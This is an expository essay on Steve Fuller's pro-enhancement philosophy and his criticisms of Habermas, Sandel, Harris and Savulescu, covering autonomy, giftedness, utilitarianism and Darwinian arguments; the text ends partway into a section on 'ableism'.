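# Steve Fuller on Human Enhancement: His Disagreements with Sandel, Habermas, Harris and Savulescu

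## The enhancement debate and how Fuller came to it

Human enhancement is the use of biomedical or other technology to raise human capacities beyond what treating illness requires. Examples include drugs that sharpen attention in healthy people and genetic changes that would give children better memories or longer lives. Philosophers argued over its ethics most intensely in the 2000s, when the sequencing of the human genome and the spread of embryo testing made choosing children's traits look like a practical matter. Steve Fuller, a sociologist and philosopher at the University of Warwick, came to the debate from outside bioethics. He favours enhancement but rejects many of its best-known defenders' arguments, and his reasons go back to earlier writings in which he sounded more like an opponent.

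The definition depends on a distinction between therapy and enhancement that is hard to maintain. The usual approach, which Norman Daniels built on Christopher Boorse's theory of health, takes normal functioning for the species as the standard. Therapy brings people up to that standard or keeps them there, while enhancement takes them past it. In 1990 the physicians David Allen and Norman Fost challenged this approach with the case of two short boys, each of whom will grow to about 160 centimetres without treatment. One lacks growth hormone because of a brain tumour. The other has normal hormone levels and very short parents. Being short will disadvantage them equally, and the same injections might help both, yet only the first boy's treatment counts as therapy. Regulators do not always follow this distinction. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved growth hormone for children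 who are very short for no known medical reason.

If the line between therapy and enhancement matters morally, a doctor may have a duty to provide therapy but no duty to enhance, or even a duty to refuse. If it doesn't, doctors need only weigh the benefits and risks of each intervention, and vaccination, which gives healthy people an immunity they would otherwise lack, starts to look like an enhancement that almost everybody already accepts.

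Commentators came to sort the participants into two camps. Bioconservatives oppose most or all enhancement because they think it would damage human goods. Bioliberals would leave it largely to individual choice. Two of the most prominent critics of enhancement were not conservatives in the party-political sense. Jürgen Habermas, the German social theorist who died on 14 March 2026 (Moulson 2026), published *The Future of Human Nature* in German in 2001 and in English in 2003. He feared that people whose parents had designed their genes could no longer see their lives as of their own making. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, made his case in *The Case against Perfection*, a 2004 magazine article that became a book in 2007. He worried that the drive to master our talents would destroy our sense of them as gifts.

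On the other side, the British bioethicist John Harris argued in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007) that enhancement is often a moral duty. Julian Savulescu, an Australian philosopher who spent most of this period at Oxford, had argued in 2001 for "procreative beneficence", the principle that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. The label "bioliberal" fits these two a little loosely, because they go beyond asking the state not to interfere and say what people ought to choose, though they still leave the decision to those people.

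### Bioliberalism as a term of abuse

Fuller trained in the history, philosophy and sociology of science. Malapi-Nelson (2018), in *On a Study of Steve Fuller*, credits him with founding social epistemology, the study of how societies organise the pursuit of knowledge and how they should. He became interested in biotechnology because he feared for social science. He thought that sociology and socialism would have little purpose once people explained human differences by genes and left individuals to manage those differences.

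*Back to the Future with Bioliberalism* (Fuller, 2004) started from Margaret Thatcher's remark in a 1987 magazine interview that there is no such thing as society, only individuals and families. Fuller argued that much of the academic world had since drifted to the same view while presenting it as progressive, and he called this drift "bioliberalism". He opposed it with an idea he attributed to the founders of socialism and social science, that humanity is "a project in the making". In this view, humanity is what the animal *Homo sapiens* may become if institutions organise it in certain ways, though it may never get there. The project also requires every member of the species to take part as an equal.

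It can be wrecked either by ranking people so that some can never be equal participants, or by playing down the difference between humans and other animals until being human has no special status. Fuller saw both happening at once in the politics of his own day. Socialists had traditionally extended equality to all members of *Homo sapiens* and only to them. Neo-liberals now denied that it extended to all humans, and ecologists denied that it extended only to humans. Nineteenth-century conservatives and liberals had fought over labour power, and whether to tie workers to their land and guilds or free them to enter the market. Their successors, the ecologists and neo-liberals, were fighting over genetic potential. Ecologists were trying to shield it from patents and "bioprospectors", while neo-liberals wanted people to trade it freely and take responsibility for the results.

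The neo-liberal half of this picture is the one that bears on enhancement, and Fuller thought it amounted to eugenics by devolution. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who gave eugenics its academic standing in Britain, called themselves scientific socialists. One of their targets was the House of Lords, where a single illustrious ancestor could keep generations of unproductive descendants in power. For governments impatient with the cost and slowness of redistribution, eugenics offered what Fuller, citing the historian Garland Allen, called "socialism on the cheap". But the state's tools were either weak, such as tax breaks, or repellent, such as sterilisation. Genetic counselling and prenatal screening provided options between these extremes that most people could accept, and the decision passed from the state to families and their doctors.

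Fuller's main example was a series of French court rulings that recognised something like a right not to have been born, where those responsible for a birth could have foreseen a seriously disadvantaged life. Fuller was troubled that the judges treated disability purely as a liability for which only parents and doctors were responsible, and never as a reason for law and society to adapt. The example is weaker than he made it, because the French parliament overrode the rulings in March 2002, two years before his essay came out. Under the new law, nobody can claim damages for the mere fact of having been born. The law also made the lifelong costs of a disability a matter for national solidarity, which is close to the answer Fuller wanted.

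He also had a statistical argument. Nobody can fully predict how genes act on one another and on the body, and the environment adds more uncertainty. Preventing every case of a genetic disability would therefore mean preventing the birth of everyone who carries the marker, including many who would never have developed the condition. He called a society that did this intolerably risk-averse. The argument works for markers that only raise the odds of a condition, but not for Down's syndrome, the subject of one of the French cases he cited. An extra copy of chromosome 21 all but guarantees the syndrome, and only its severity is uncertain.

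Fuller reversed the common view that the welfare state reduces risk while the free market accepts it. In his account, bioliberals try to prevent bad lives before they begin, whereas a welfare state pools risk so that people can take chances that none of them could take alone. Ten years later he based a policy on this idea.

None of this made Fuller hostile to genetic technology. He cited a figure of more than 95 per cent for the overlap between human DNA and that of most other animals. An ecologist sees in this a reason for equal rights, but Fuller's "old socialist" would see a case for gene therapy, animal experiments and transplants of animal organs into people. He wanted to demote genetics from a foundational science to a social tool that any party could use, much as economics had stopped belonging only to laissez-faire liberals. Citizens would then argue about genetic interventions as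 they argue about taxing inherited wealth. He even allowed that genes might one day be "transformed, obviated, supplemented, or even replaced". On this account, we are human because of what we do with our genetic potential, and the potential itself has no special dignity. That view already put him at odds with most bioconservatives, whatever he thought of the bioliberals.

### Anthropic and karmic world views

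The ecological half of the diagnosis was aimed at Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher best known for *Animal Liberation* (1975). In *A Darwinian Left* (1999), Singer argued that the left should stop believing it can remake human nature and should work with the dispositions that evolution has given us. Fuller had been answering him since 2001. In *The New Sociological Imagination* (2006), he treated the dispute as part of a much larger contrast between what he called anthropic and karmic views of the world.

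An anthropic view holds that humans have a privileged place in reality and a task that goes with it. Fuller traced it to Judaism, Christianity and Islam, which hold that humans have a special relation to God, and he counted positivism, Marxism and the welfare state among its secular heirs. A karmic view treats humans as one form of life among many, all subject to the same natural processes and none with a special claim. The word comes from Hinduism and Buddhism, but Fuller also applied it to the ancient Epicureans and modern Darwinism. The division therefore cuts across both science and religion, so a Marxist and a Catholic may be on one side, with a Buddhist and an evolutionary psychologist on the other.

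His complaint about the karmic side was as much moral as metaphysical, and he had already made it in the 2004 essay. He argued that early advocates for animals, such as Jeremy Bentham, wanted to bring animals into human company. Singer instead extended moral concern towards the whole planet and lowered the standard for a decent human life to the avoidance of suffering. People who cannot meet even that standard, such as the severely disabled, then begin to look dispensable. Fuller even claimed that the extension of rights to animals had been accompanied by a restriction of rights for some classes of humans.

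This claim is doubtful as history. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 and the 2006 United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people both date from the decades in which the animal movement grew. The claim has more force as a criticism of Singer, who does hold that parents may in some cases end the life of a severely disabled newborn. He holds this for the reason Fuller named, which is that species membership has no moral weight in his theory.

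The anthropic view, which defends human uniqueness, can lead to support for enhancement just as easily as to the opposition of Habermas and Sandel. If human beings have a special task, and their bodies are raw material for it, then leaving the body unaltered may mean neglecting the task. Fuller's later vocabulary reflects this. He places *transhumanism*, the view that science and technology should extend distinctively human powers indefinitely, on the anthropic side. *Posthumanism*, as he uses the word, is the view that the human is no longer the main bearer of value, and it belongs on Singer's side. Fuller is easy to misread because other writers use the two terms almost interchangeably.

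### Two programmes for converging technologies

A dispute over research policy then led him to write about enhancement directly. In 2002 the US National Science Foundation sponsored a report called *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, edited by the engineer Mihail Roco and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge. The European Commission followed in 2004 with a report subtitled *Shaping the Future of European Societies*, produced under the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. Fuller's *Knowledge politics and new converging technologies* (2009) compares the two programmes, drawing partly on interviews he conducted in 2006 and 2007. He interviewed Roco for three and a half hours and also spoke to Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist at Oxford and an advocate of transhumanism.

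The American plan starts with nanotechnology, because a billionth of a metre is supposed to be the smallest scale at which engineers can manipulate matter before quantum indeterminacy interferes. Work at that scale might clear arteries or repair nerves. These would be modest improvements as chemistry, but they would matter because they would open up research, first in biotechnology and information technology and eventually in cognitive science. The plan is called NBIC, after the initials of the four fields. Officials support research that is already producing results. The Office of Naval Research, for instance, mined publication data to find fast-growing fields, and the National Science Foundation paid doctoral students to work across departments from the start.

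The Europeans allowed for many convergences among many disciplines. They complained that scientists left to themselves do not bring enough ideas to market, so they proposed to steer researchers away from their habits and gave themselves more of a regulator's role. Fuller described the American approach as positive feedback and the European one as mostly negative feedback. He also pointed out that, under both approaches, some lines of inquiry lose their chance to develop when policy pulls research together.

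Fuller found two ideas of what needs improving behind the policy language. The American phrase, "improving human performance", meant making individuals and their offspring smarter and stronger, in the belief that changing individuals could speed up evolution for the benefit of the species. The European phrase suggested something more holistic and less invasive. He judged that the Americans were winning, at least in ideology. Before 2002, the term "converging technologies" appeared mostly in writing about business information systems and teaching. Afterwards it meant the American project, and scholars cited the European reports mainly as criticism of that project. He did not think the ambition was new. In 1934 Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation had asked whether genetics could advance far enough to breed "superior men", in a statement that helped lay the ground for funding molecular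 biology.

Read after the 2004 essay, the comparison leaves Fuller with an awkward choice. The Americans wanted to remake human beings but focused on individuals, while the Europeans considered society but wanted much less change. He also suspected that the main obstacles would be more ethical than technical, since enhancements would probably arrive before the public was willing to test them. The paper therefore turns to the philosophers, in a section that takes its heading from the title of Harris's book.

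### From diagnosis to advocacy

By this time Fuller was also writing a good deal about religion. In 2005 he testified for the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, which wanted biology pupils to hear about intelligent design, the claim that living things show evidence of a designing mind. He lost a lot of goodwill among scientists and philosophers as a result, but his testimony belongs to the same line of thought, since he thinks the belief that humans share in God's creative intelligence has historically driven science forward.

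*Humanity 2.0* (2011) brought the theology and the biotechnology together. Remedios (2013), in a review for the London School of Economics, presented it as a book about what remains distinctive in human beings as biology and computing blur the old boundaries. The Breakthrough Institute's profile, *Steve Fuller*, similarly describes his research as concerned with whether "humanity" can survive as a concept under pressure from trans- and posthuman tendencies. These descriptions leave open whether Fuller supports transhumanism. *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), which he wrote with Veronika Lipinska, makes his support clear in its subtitle, *A Foundation for Transhumanism*. The book defends the proactionary principle, a policy of treating risk as an opportunity and protecting experiment.

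Fuller's position changed, but less than the titles suggest. He never held that human nature as we find it deserves protection, and in 2004 he was already prepared to see genes replaced. He also never came to see enhancement as a private matter between parents and clinics. In 2004 he defended the welfare state on the grounds that it pools risk, and pooled risk later became his basis for encouraging people to experiment. His sense of where the human project might go did change. The 2004 essay still tied that project to *Homo sapiens* and made its maintenance a socialist cause. A decade later he was offering foundations to a movement many of whose members hope to leave the biological body behind.

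In the essay, Fuller faulted both ecologists and neo-liberals for dropping the welfare of the most vulnerable as an explicit goal of policy. His later position has to meet the same standard, because a programme that invites people to take risks with their own bodies will injure some of them, and they will need care.

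## Fuller against Habermas and Sandel

Fuller's 2009 paper discusses Habermas in a single paragraph, much of which corrects Harris. Fuller thinks Harris was right to reject Habermas's case against designing children but used a poor argument. Sandel appears only in a footnote and a list of opponents. Habermas and Sandel both wrote more guarded books than Fuller's remarks suggest.

### The designed child

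Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, argued against "liberal eugenics", his name for leaving changes to an embryo's genome to the parents' discretion. He thinks that to lead lives of their own, people have to be able to regard their aims as coming from themselves, and that this requires a starting point no other person has arranged. Ordinary conception provides one, because two sets of chromosomes combine by chance and nobody intends the result. He borrows from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who connected our ability to begin something new with the fact that every birth is a new beginning.

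When parents pick a trait for a purpose, their intention replaces chance. Parents have always had plans for their children, but they have mostly pursued them by talking, and a child can answer back. An adult can also work out, even years later, how her upbringing shaped her and break with it. She cannot do this with an edited gene, which Habermas calls "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". She suffers no harm if she happens to want the life her parents had in mind, but otherwise she shares the authorship of her life with people whose decision she can never revise.

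Habermas then turns to equality. Children outgrow their dependence on their parents, and a society of equals, he argues, assumes that no one depends permanently on another. Children can never beget their parents, but that relation concerns only their existence. A designer also decides what the child is like, and the two can never change places. Habermas fears that people who know they were designed will find it hard to see themselves as their parents' equals. He thinks a morality of equal respect depends on their being able to do so.

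Habermas makes an exception for treatment. He argues that parents can presume a child's consent to an intervention that prevents an extreme evil practically anyone would want to avoid. They cannot presume consent to one that gives the child a brilliant memory, because they cannot know what it will mean in that child's life, and being unable to forget can be a curse.

According to Fuller, Harris replied that child-rearing has always been partly instrumental. Parents used to shape their children loosely, by putting them in the right surroundings, and drugs or genetic changes would only make this shaping more precise. Harris argued more bluntly in a magazine article about his book that if being shaped by other people's acts and omissions rules out autonomy, nobody has ever been autonomous. He also said that parents cannot wait for consent before they vaccinate, and that a child can no more consent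 to being left unenhanced than to being enhanced. His main example of enhancement was research into making cells resistant to HIV and cancer.

Fuller thought this "utilitarian response" would not sway Habermas, who would not give up autonomy for any benefit. That is a little unfair to Harris, who denied that the child loses any autonomy. But Fuller was right that the reply would fail, and Habermas had already explained why in a postscript. There he imagines parents who drill a gifted child to become a soloist before she is old enough to accept or refuse. He grants that the results may be as specific and irreversible as those of a genetic change, and concludes that the drilling deserves the same criticism. The cancer example also fails against Habermas, since resistance to cancer is about as good a candidate for presumed consent as anyone could find.

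Harris's point about omissions is harder to dismiss. Habermas admits that once parents can choose their children's genes, any young person, engineered or not, can treat her genome as the result of something her parents did or failed to do. Parents who refuse the technology are then answerable for refusing it, and a single family cannot escape responsibility by abstaining. Only a general ban could remove that responsibility, so Habermas's argument makes more sense as a case for a ban than as advice to parents.

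### Two replies and a reluctant violinist

Fuller would have preferred Harris to say that autonomy is a matter of procedure, meaning that we respect it by treating people in a certain way, whatever we know about their origins or make-up. Fuller appeals to the "veil of ignorance" of the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own talents or social position. People behind the veil would be unlikely to write rules that favour the naturally conceived, since any of them might turn out to be engineered. Fuller could also have used Rawls's view, which Sandel (2004) notes with disapproval in *The Case Against Perfection*, that people choosing in this way would want the best genetic endowment for their descendants.

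Second, Fuller replies that enhancement research may strengthen the material basis of autonomy, because much of it aims to reverse the effects of earlier causes. He mentions stem cells that regenerate tissue and the removal of memories, as in the 2004 film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*. People who could do such things would have more options as they aged, not fewer as we now expect.

Musical talent, one of Habermas's examples, is a good test case. Suppose parents want their daughter to be a concert violinist, so they have the embryo altered to give her a fine ear and quick fingers. She finds out at sixteen, when she wants to be a geologist.

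The procedural reply establishes how other people must treat the girl. Her parents may not force her to practise, and no court will hold that she owes anyone a career. Habermas agrees with all of this. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy had already put a similar objection to him, asking why a person's origins should affect her moral standing if everyone treats her as a responsible equal. He answered that the injury is to her understanding of herself and does not come from how others treat her. Everyone may respect the girl's rights while she still feels that her ear for pitch is somebody else's project. As Fuller states it, the procedural reply does not address this injury.

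A stronger version of the argument is that each person learns to see themselves as the author of their own life largely because others treat them that way, by asking for their reasons and holding them to their word. Habermas himself believes that people become individuals through this kind of exchange. If so, sixteen years of it should count for more than one fact about her conception. She also has somewhat more room to challenge that fact than he suggests. Nobody can argue with a gene, edited or not, but she can argue with her parents, who intended the edit. Habermas himself imagines a young person demanding to know why their parents chose one talent and not another.

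Criticism about procedure is also awkward for Habermas, because he had long held that philosophy should work out fair procedures and leave ideas of the good life to the people living it. *Ruptured formalism*, a review of the book in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, observes that bioethics forced him to abandon his refusal to deal with evaluative questions. He defends the change by arguing that fair procedures need participants who already see themselves as free and equal, so he cannot be indifferent to anything that might stop them seeing themselves this way. But he offers no evidence that being engineered would do so. Harris objected to Habermas's claim that enhancement "might well" harm a person's moral status on the grounds that it also might well not.

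Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, thinks critics are wrong to treat Habermas's argument as a prediction about genes and personality. On Wienmeister's reading, Habermas is asking what sort of beings we want to be, and the exact effect of a given gene is irrelevant. This protects his argument from the objection that some engineered violinists will be perfectly content. It also makes the argument somewhat weaker, since he concedes that such reflections supply no conclusive moral argument, only a reason for caution.

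Fuller's second reply addresses Habermas's argument more directly. Habermas says that his objection would become irrelevant if the person could painlessly revoke the change, or if she had chosen it. Research that reverses earlier causes could therefore undermine his argument, which depends on the change being irrevocable. If the girl could take a treatment at eighteen that removed the talent, he would have little left to object to.

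Fuller's examples do not show that such a change can be reversed. Stem cells that repair an old heart will not undo a design that has shaped a brain since before birth. Erasing the girl's knowledge that she was engineered might end her distress, but Habermas has considered the child who never finds out, and he says that parents who hide the truth add deception to the original wrong. The film is also an odd choice to support erasing memories, since its hero changes his mind during the procedure and tries to hide his memories from the technicians. No existing treatment could give the girl back a childhood arranged around the violin. The reply would work for children born after somebody has found a way to reverse the change, which is a reason to develop the reversal first, but Fuller does not ask for that.

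Fuller had another argument against Habermas that he did not use here. Earlier in the same paper, he complains that enthusiasts talk about genes as if each carried some socially important trait, when biologists are learning to manipulate proteins, whose effects do not match our social categories. He meant this as a warning to transhumanists, but it also counts against Habermas's talk of "programmed" persons. If nobody can write "violinist" into a genome, the girl's cells contain some altered proteins, and the plan existed only in her parents' heads. Habermas could answer that a plan with any lasting biological effect is enough for his purposes. Lenny Moss, a philosopher of biology whom Fuller cites on the two ideas of the gene, criticized Habermas directly. In *Contra habermas and towards a critical theory of human nature*, Moss (2006) called Habermas's rejection of liberal eugenics a cure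 worse than the disease.

### Sandel on gifts and fair play

Sandel thinks the autonomy argument fails. His disagreement with Habermas on this point is easy to miss when Fuller lists them together. Sandel points out that no child chooses its genes, since chance determines them if parents don't. He also argues that concern for children's autonomy can't explain why people feel uneasy about adults who enhance themselves.

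In his footnote, Fuller calls Sandel's book a "rearguard attempt" to halt enhancement. He says Sandel argues that the unlimited promotion of abilities violates the integrity of established social practices, including games, that rest on norms of fair play. This is half right, because Sandel does say that genetically altered athletes corrupt sport, which he thinks honours the cultivation and display of natural talents. But he rejects the argument from fairness. Some athletes have always had better genes than others and nobody calls their victories unfair, so enhancement would be no less fair if it were safe and open to all. Similarly, he argues that the state could subsidise height treatments to make access equal, but we would still have to ask whether we want them.

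Sandel has more sympathy for the complaint that drugs devalue effort, but he denies that this is the main problem, since nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves more acclaim. He says the deeper danger is a "drive to mastery" (the same passage appears in the 2007 book that Fuller cites). This drive threatens our sense of giftedness, the recognition that our talents are not wholly our own doing and that not everything in the world is ours to use as we like.

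Sandel's central case is parenthood. We choose our friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but we take our children as they come, and this teaches what the theologian William F. May calls an "openness to the unbidden". Parents who design a child lose some of that openness even if the child grows up free and happy. Sandel would therefore worry about the young violinist's parents rather than, as Habermas would, about the violinist herself. Neither of Fuller's replies to Habermas addresses this concern. Sandel agrees with Harris that genetic improvement resembles the coaching and managing that ambitious families already do, but, like Habermas, he takes the resemblance as a reason to object to the coaching.

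Sandel thinks that control over our genes would weaken the sympathy on which help for the badly off depends, a loss that ought to have interested Fuller. Sandel compares this to insurance. People pool their risks because they do not know what will happen to them. If genetic tests could assure the healthy that they would stay healthy, they would leave the pool, and everyone else's premiums would soar. Similarly, successful people have reason to share because their talents were luck, and they would feel that reason less strongly if talents became achievements. Blame would spread as well, so that a coach who now criticises a player for standing in the wrong place might one day criticise him for being too short.

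This is close to Fuller's own complaint in 2004 that bioliberals leave individual families liable for misfortune. He wants the state to insure people against the risks of enhancement, so he needs the solidarity that Sandel expects enhancement to erode. A government can make contributions compulsory, but only if voters keep supporting it. Calling the book a rearguard action does not solve this problem.

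### The natural law charge

Fuller returned to the pair in *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist*, a review of *We Have Always Been Cyborgs* (2022) by the philosopher Stefan Sorgner. He distinguishes critics who make natural law arguments openly from critics who make them implicitly. In a natural law argument, human nature itself sets moral limits on what anyone may do to human beings. He places theologians and Leon Kass, who chaired George W. Bush's council on bioethics, in the first group, and Sandel and Habermas in the second. Fuller makes this charge in passing and does not argue for it. In 2009 he had already said that these critics and Harris believe in a robust human nature.

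The charge mostly fails against Habermas. He writes that his criticism does not depend on any "natural" or "holy" order that engineers might overstep, and his position on revocable changes supports this. Someone who thought that tampering with nature is wrong would object even to a reversible change, or to one that an adult chose for herself, but Habermas's argument applies to neither. In *What is Bioconservatism?*, Suuronen (2024) separates two kinds of bioconservative. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama defends a human nature rooted in our genes, while Habermas, following Arendt, defends human openness, meaning the conditions in which people without any fixed essence can live freely among one another. Suuronen adds that in 2011 Habermas said he would "happily" be called bioconservative, though not conservative in any political sense.

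The charge is still partly right. Habermas thinks that a person must experience her body as natural to feel at home in it, and he bases a restriction on a biological fact, the randomness of conception. He thinks this fact matters only because of what our self-understanding requires, but he supposes that human beings everywhere require it, which is a large claim. Still, he and Fuller are closer than the charge implies. Fuller once called humanity "a project in the making", and Habermas, as Suuronen reads him, also thinks we are unfinished. Fuller concludes that we may rework the body, while Habermas concludes that nobody may begin the reworking on someone who cannot yet answer.

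Sandel is more open to Fuller's charge than Habermas is. He says that medicine which heals "does not desecrate nature but honors it", because it lets a child's natural capacities flourish. That makes nature the standard for what doctors may do. He also says that giftedness is partly a religious idea whose appeal reaches beyond religion. Kahane (2011) disputes this in *Mastery Without Mystery*. He argues that if God exists, everything happens by somebody's choice and nothing is unbidden, so a believer who accepts a child as she comes is accepting a plan. Atheists do face real chance, but Kahane sees no reason why they should leave to chance what they could improve. He suspects that Sandel is asking us to keep to our place in a cosmic order, and he finds it implausible that, without God, a purely natural order could determine how we should live. His argument supports something very like Fuller's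 charge.

Hauskeller (2011) defends Sandel in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*. Kass had objected that nature's gifts include smallpox and cancer, and Harris had made much the same objection. Hauskeller replies that they confuse the gifted with the merely given. A gift is a good thing that we have not earned, and it need not come from anyone in particular. On this account, enhancement harms the people who do it because they lose their humility, and Sandel can argue this without appealing to natural law.

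However, Sandel needs a further standard to say where enhancement should stop, because a woman can be grateful for good hearing and still want better. He appeals to natural capacity to distinguish a doctor who restores her hearing, and so honours the gift, from one who sharpens it beyond the normal range, and so offends against it. Fuller's word "implicit" is fair here.

### Arguing with believers

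Fuller nonetheless thinks Harris is almost completely blind to the truth in his opponents' concerns, perhaps because Harris has so little religious sensibility. In his article, Harris does dismiss Habermas's reasoning as "quasi-religious", and Hauskeller quotes Harris as saying that he does not regard humility as a virtue.

Fuller draws on Ludwig Feuerbach, the nineteenth-century German philosopher who held that God is a projection of what humans value in themselves, which they then use to judge themselves. Fuller suggests that radical transhumanists do something similar when they hold that humans may rightly sacrifice themselves for another being that would realise those values more fully. Someone with a feeling for religion would recognise that demand and take it seriously. This is the truth Fuller finds in Habermas and Sandel, rather than the claim that we should leave our bodies alone.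 They do not describe their worries in this way, though, so the insight he credits them with is largely his own.

Fuller takes the same position in his policy recommendations. He names natural law objections as one of two obstacles to bringing enhancement into the welfare system, and he does not want them to go unchallenged for the sake of political tolerance. He thinks people should ask the objectors whether everything about the human body is sacrosanct and, if so, why. Jews, Christians and Muslims have disagreed about this within their own traditions, so the loudest religious critics may not speak for their faiths.

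Ten years later, Fuller took the same approach with an Italian theologian. In *A debate between Steve Fuller and Giuseppe Tanzella-Nitti* (Fuller and Tanzella-Nitti, 2019), they disagreed over how far Christians should let science remake the human being. Fuller argued that the Bible does not tie humanity to a fixed animal species. God made humans in his own image, and on Fuller's reading they became a distinct species only after the Fall, as a demotion. He also argued that imitating Christ has never meant conforming to a natural pattern, and he urged the Church to be more adventurous. Tanzella-Nitti replied that progress will be an illusion unless it respects the foundations of what a creature is.

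Fuller's reading of Genesis is shaky. God forms man from dust and tells the first humans to multiply before anyone has sinned, so they seem to have had bodies like ours from the start. But Fuller does at least argue with believers about a text they share. Habermas had done the same from the other side of the debate. In the lecture that closes *The Future of Human Nature*, he takes the verse about God creating man in his own image and tries to restate it for nonbelievers. On his reading, God can make human beings and leave them free because he is not one of them. A person is only a peer of other people, so Habermas asks whether the first person to decide another's nature would not destroy the equal freedom between them.

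## Fuller against Harris and Savulescu

Harris is on Fuller's side of the enhancement debate, but Fuller criticizes him much more than Habermas and Sandel in the 2009 paper. Fuller calls him probably the most intellectually challenging moral philosopher writing in Britain, a compliment Harris repeats in his CV, hosted by Academia Europaea (2019). Fuller then argues for several pages that Harris has not seen what follows from his own premises. Fuller's remarks on Savulescu would fit in a paragraph.

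### The duty to enhance

Harris counts anything that makes "a difference for the better" as an enhancement, as the Progress Educational Trust, a British genetics and fertility charity, notes in its review of *Enhancing Evolution*. Spectacles, books and vaccines therefore already qualify, and a change that left people worse off would not. Rubin (2008), in *Beyond Mankind*, complains that on this definition nobody can oppose enhancement without opposing good things. Harris admits that the argument is "trivially true".

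In *Getting better all the time*, Harris bases a duty to enhance on two familiar duties, to do good and not to harm. He argues that parents who could protect a child against heart disease but choose not to leave the child more vulnerable than necessary. It makes no difference whether the child would otherwise have been ill or merely normal, so the line between therapy and enhancement loses its moral importance.

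Harris mostly leaves this duty to people's consciences. Under what he calls the democratic presumption, citizens may act on their own values unless they pose a serious and present danger to others or to society. He accepts that some people will be able to buy advantages that others can't, and that mortals and near-immortals may have to live side by side, because a benefit to a few is still a benefit. But Rubin points out an exception, in which Harris lets the general welfare override an individual's choice to go on living. Harris thinks that if very long lives left too little room for new people and ideas, society might have to decide collectively that those who have had "fair innings" should die at the appropriate time.

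The Progress Educational Trust's reviewer worries instead that parents could never do enough. Echolocation would make a child's life slightly better, so parents would seem to have a duty to provide it, and then the next improvement. Any duty to do good is open-ended in this way, and people who give to charity accept this. But Harris calls the improvement of life and health "mandatory", and he offers no way to tell which improvements parents may skip.

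### Whose welfare counts

Harris defends enhancement on utilitarian grounds, and Fuller objects that utilitarians need not protect individuals. Fuller says Harris treats the greatest good of the greatest number as something for each person to work out alone, provided they leave others free to do the same. In Fuller's view, Harris reads Bentham as if he had simply continued the work of John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher of individual rights. Singer, whom Fuller had been attacking for years, is closer to Bentham's original aim of adding up welfare across everyone. A utilitarian of this kind may ask whether it is worth repeatedly enhancing someone whose body works badly when surgeons could transplant the parts that still work into people who would make better use of them.

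Fuller takes his illustration from *The Curious Enlightenment of Professor Caritat* (1996), a satirical novel by the political theorist Steven Lukes. Its hero visits Utilitaria, a country whose motto is "From Welfare to Farewell". As Fuller tells it, the citizens think of their legacy as the organs they can leave to fitter people once medical spending on their own bodies stops paying off. He thinks Lukes was too mild, because if other animals' welfare also counts, the state might move genes among species as investors move capital, and might cull some humans to keep the ecology sustainable. Fuller says that Nazi Germany was the first society to claim to act on this principle. The comparison is strained, because the Nazis killed for a supposed master race, while Singer denies that belonging to any biological group gives a being greater moral weight.

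Fuller is disappointed that Harris's book avoids Singer and this line of thought. But Harris had considered organ redistribution long before, in "The Survival Lottery" (1975), which imagines a society that gives everyone a number. When transplants would save two or more patients, a computer draws a healthy person's number, and doctors kill that person for the organs. Harris argued that the usual objections to this scheme are weaker than they look.

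Harris's lottery differs importantly from Utilitaria because it exposes healthy people to the same risk and does not single out the unproductive. Harris has also defended people's entitlement to medical care regardless of their age, disability or life expectancy. That commitment to equality answers Fuller's fear about the "deficient" patient, but it does not follow from adding up welfare. Fuller is therefore right that the utilitarian premises are not enough, although Harris had considered the alternative, contrary to what Fuller suggests.

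### Darwin, Mendel and Lamarck

Fuller also finds Harris's faith in Darwin "touching". Natural selection has no goal. It preserves whichever variants leave the most offspring in their current environment, and an ability that helps in one environment may disappear in the next. Fuller imagines a badly overheated planet on which the best-adapted humans are those who disturb their surroundings least. They might have advanced intellects but very little capacity to act at a distance, which would make some of the people we now call disabled, such as Stephen Hawking, the forerunners of the new species. He also suggests that a *Tyrannosaurus* would be embarrassed by its descendant, today's puny lizard. Dinosaurs' living descendants are birds, not lizards, but the example would work equally well with a hen.

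Artificial selection means breeding plants or animals for a desired trait. Anyone who hopes to direct evolution has to believe that breeders can outdo nature. Fuller says that Darwin stressed how different artificial selection was from natural selection, which is only half true. Darwin did consider human efforts feeble compared with nature's, but he opened *On the Origin of Species* with pigeon fanciers and other breeders because he wanted readers to see natural selection as a similar process.

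Darwin also lacked a sound theory of heredity. Gregor Mendel's pea experiments laid the foundations of one in the 1860s, but biologists took little notice until 1900. For Fuller, enhancement makes sense only if "Mendel trumps Darwin", meaning that people understand heredity well enough to choose its results. Otherwise nature will keep undoing their work.

Fuller recommends Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who preceded Darwin, for a different reason. Lamarck thought that creatures could pass on traits they acquired by their own efforts. On Fuller's reading, he also thought that life keeps arising afresh and always develops towards a superior version of humanity. Biologists have long rejected these ideas, but Fuller values Lamarck as a guide to the moral debate. Darwin tied each species to a line of descent and a kind of body, whereas in Lamarck's scheme creatures with quite different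 bodies can be heading for the same goal. A genetic treatment that adults passed on to their children would also do by engineering what Lamarck thought creatures did by effort.

None of this weakens Harris's argument much, because he wants deliberate choice to replace natural selection. He needs from Darwin only the claim that our species has changed before and can change again. Fuller is right, however, on the narrower point that nobody can say what makes a human being better without specifying the surroundings. Resistance to cancer would be good almost anywhere, but great height or a large appetite for stimulation might not be.

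### Always already disabled

Fuller is more worried about what happens when people improve abilities one at a time. He calls this programme "ableism", a word that usually means prejudice against disabled people, but he uses it to mean promoting abilities without limit, whatever species has them. He associates the programme with Gregor Wolbring, a scholar at the University of Calgary who describes himself as "a thalidomider and a wheelchair user".

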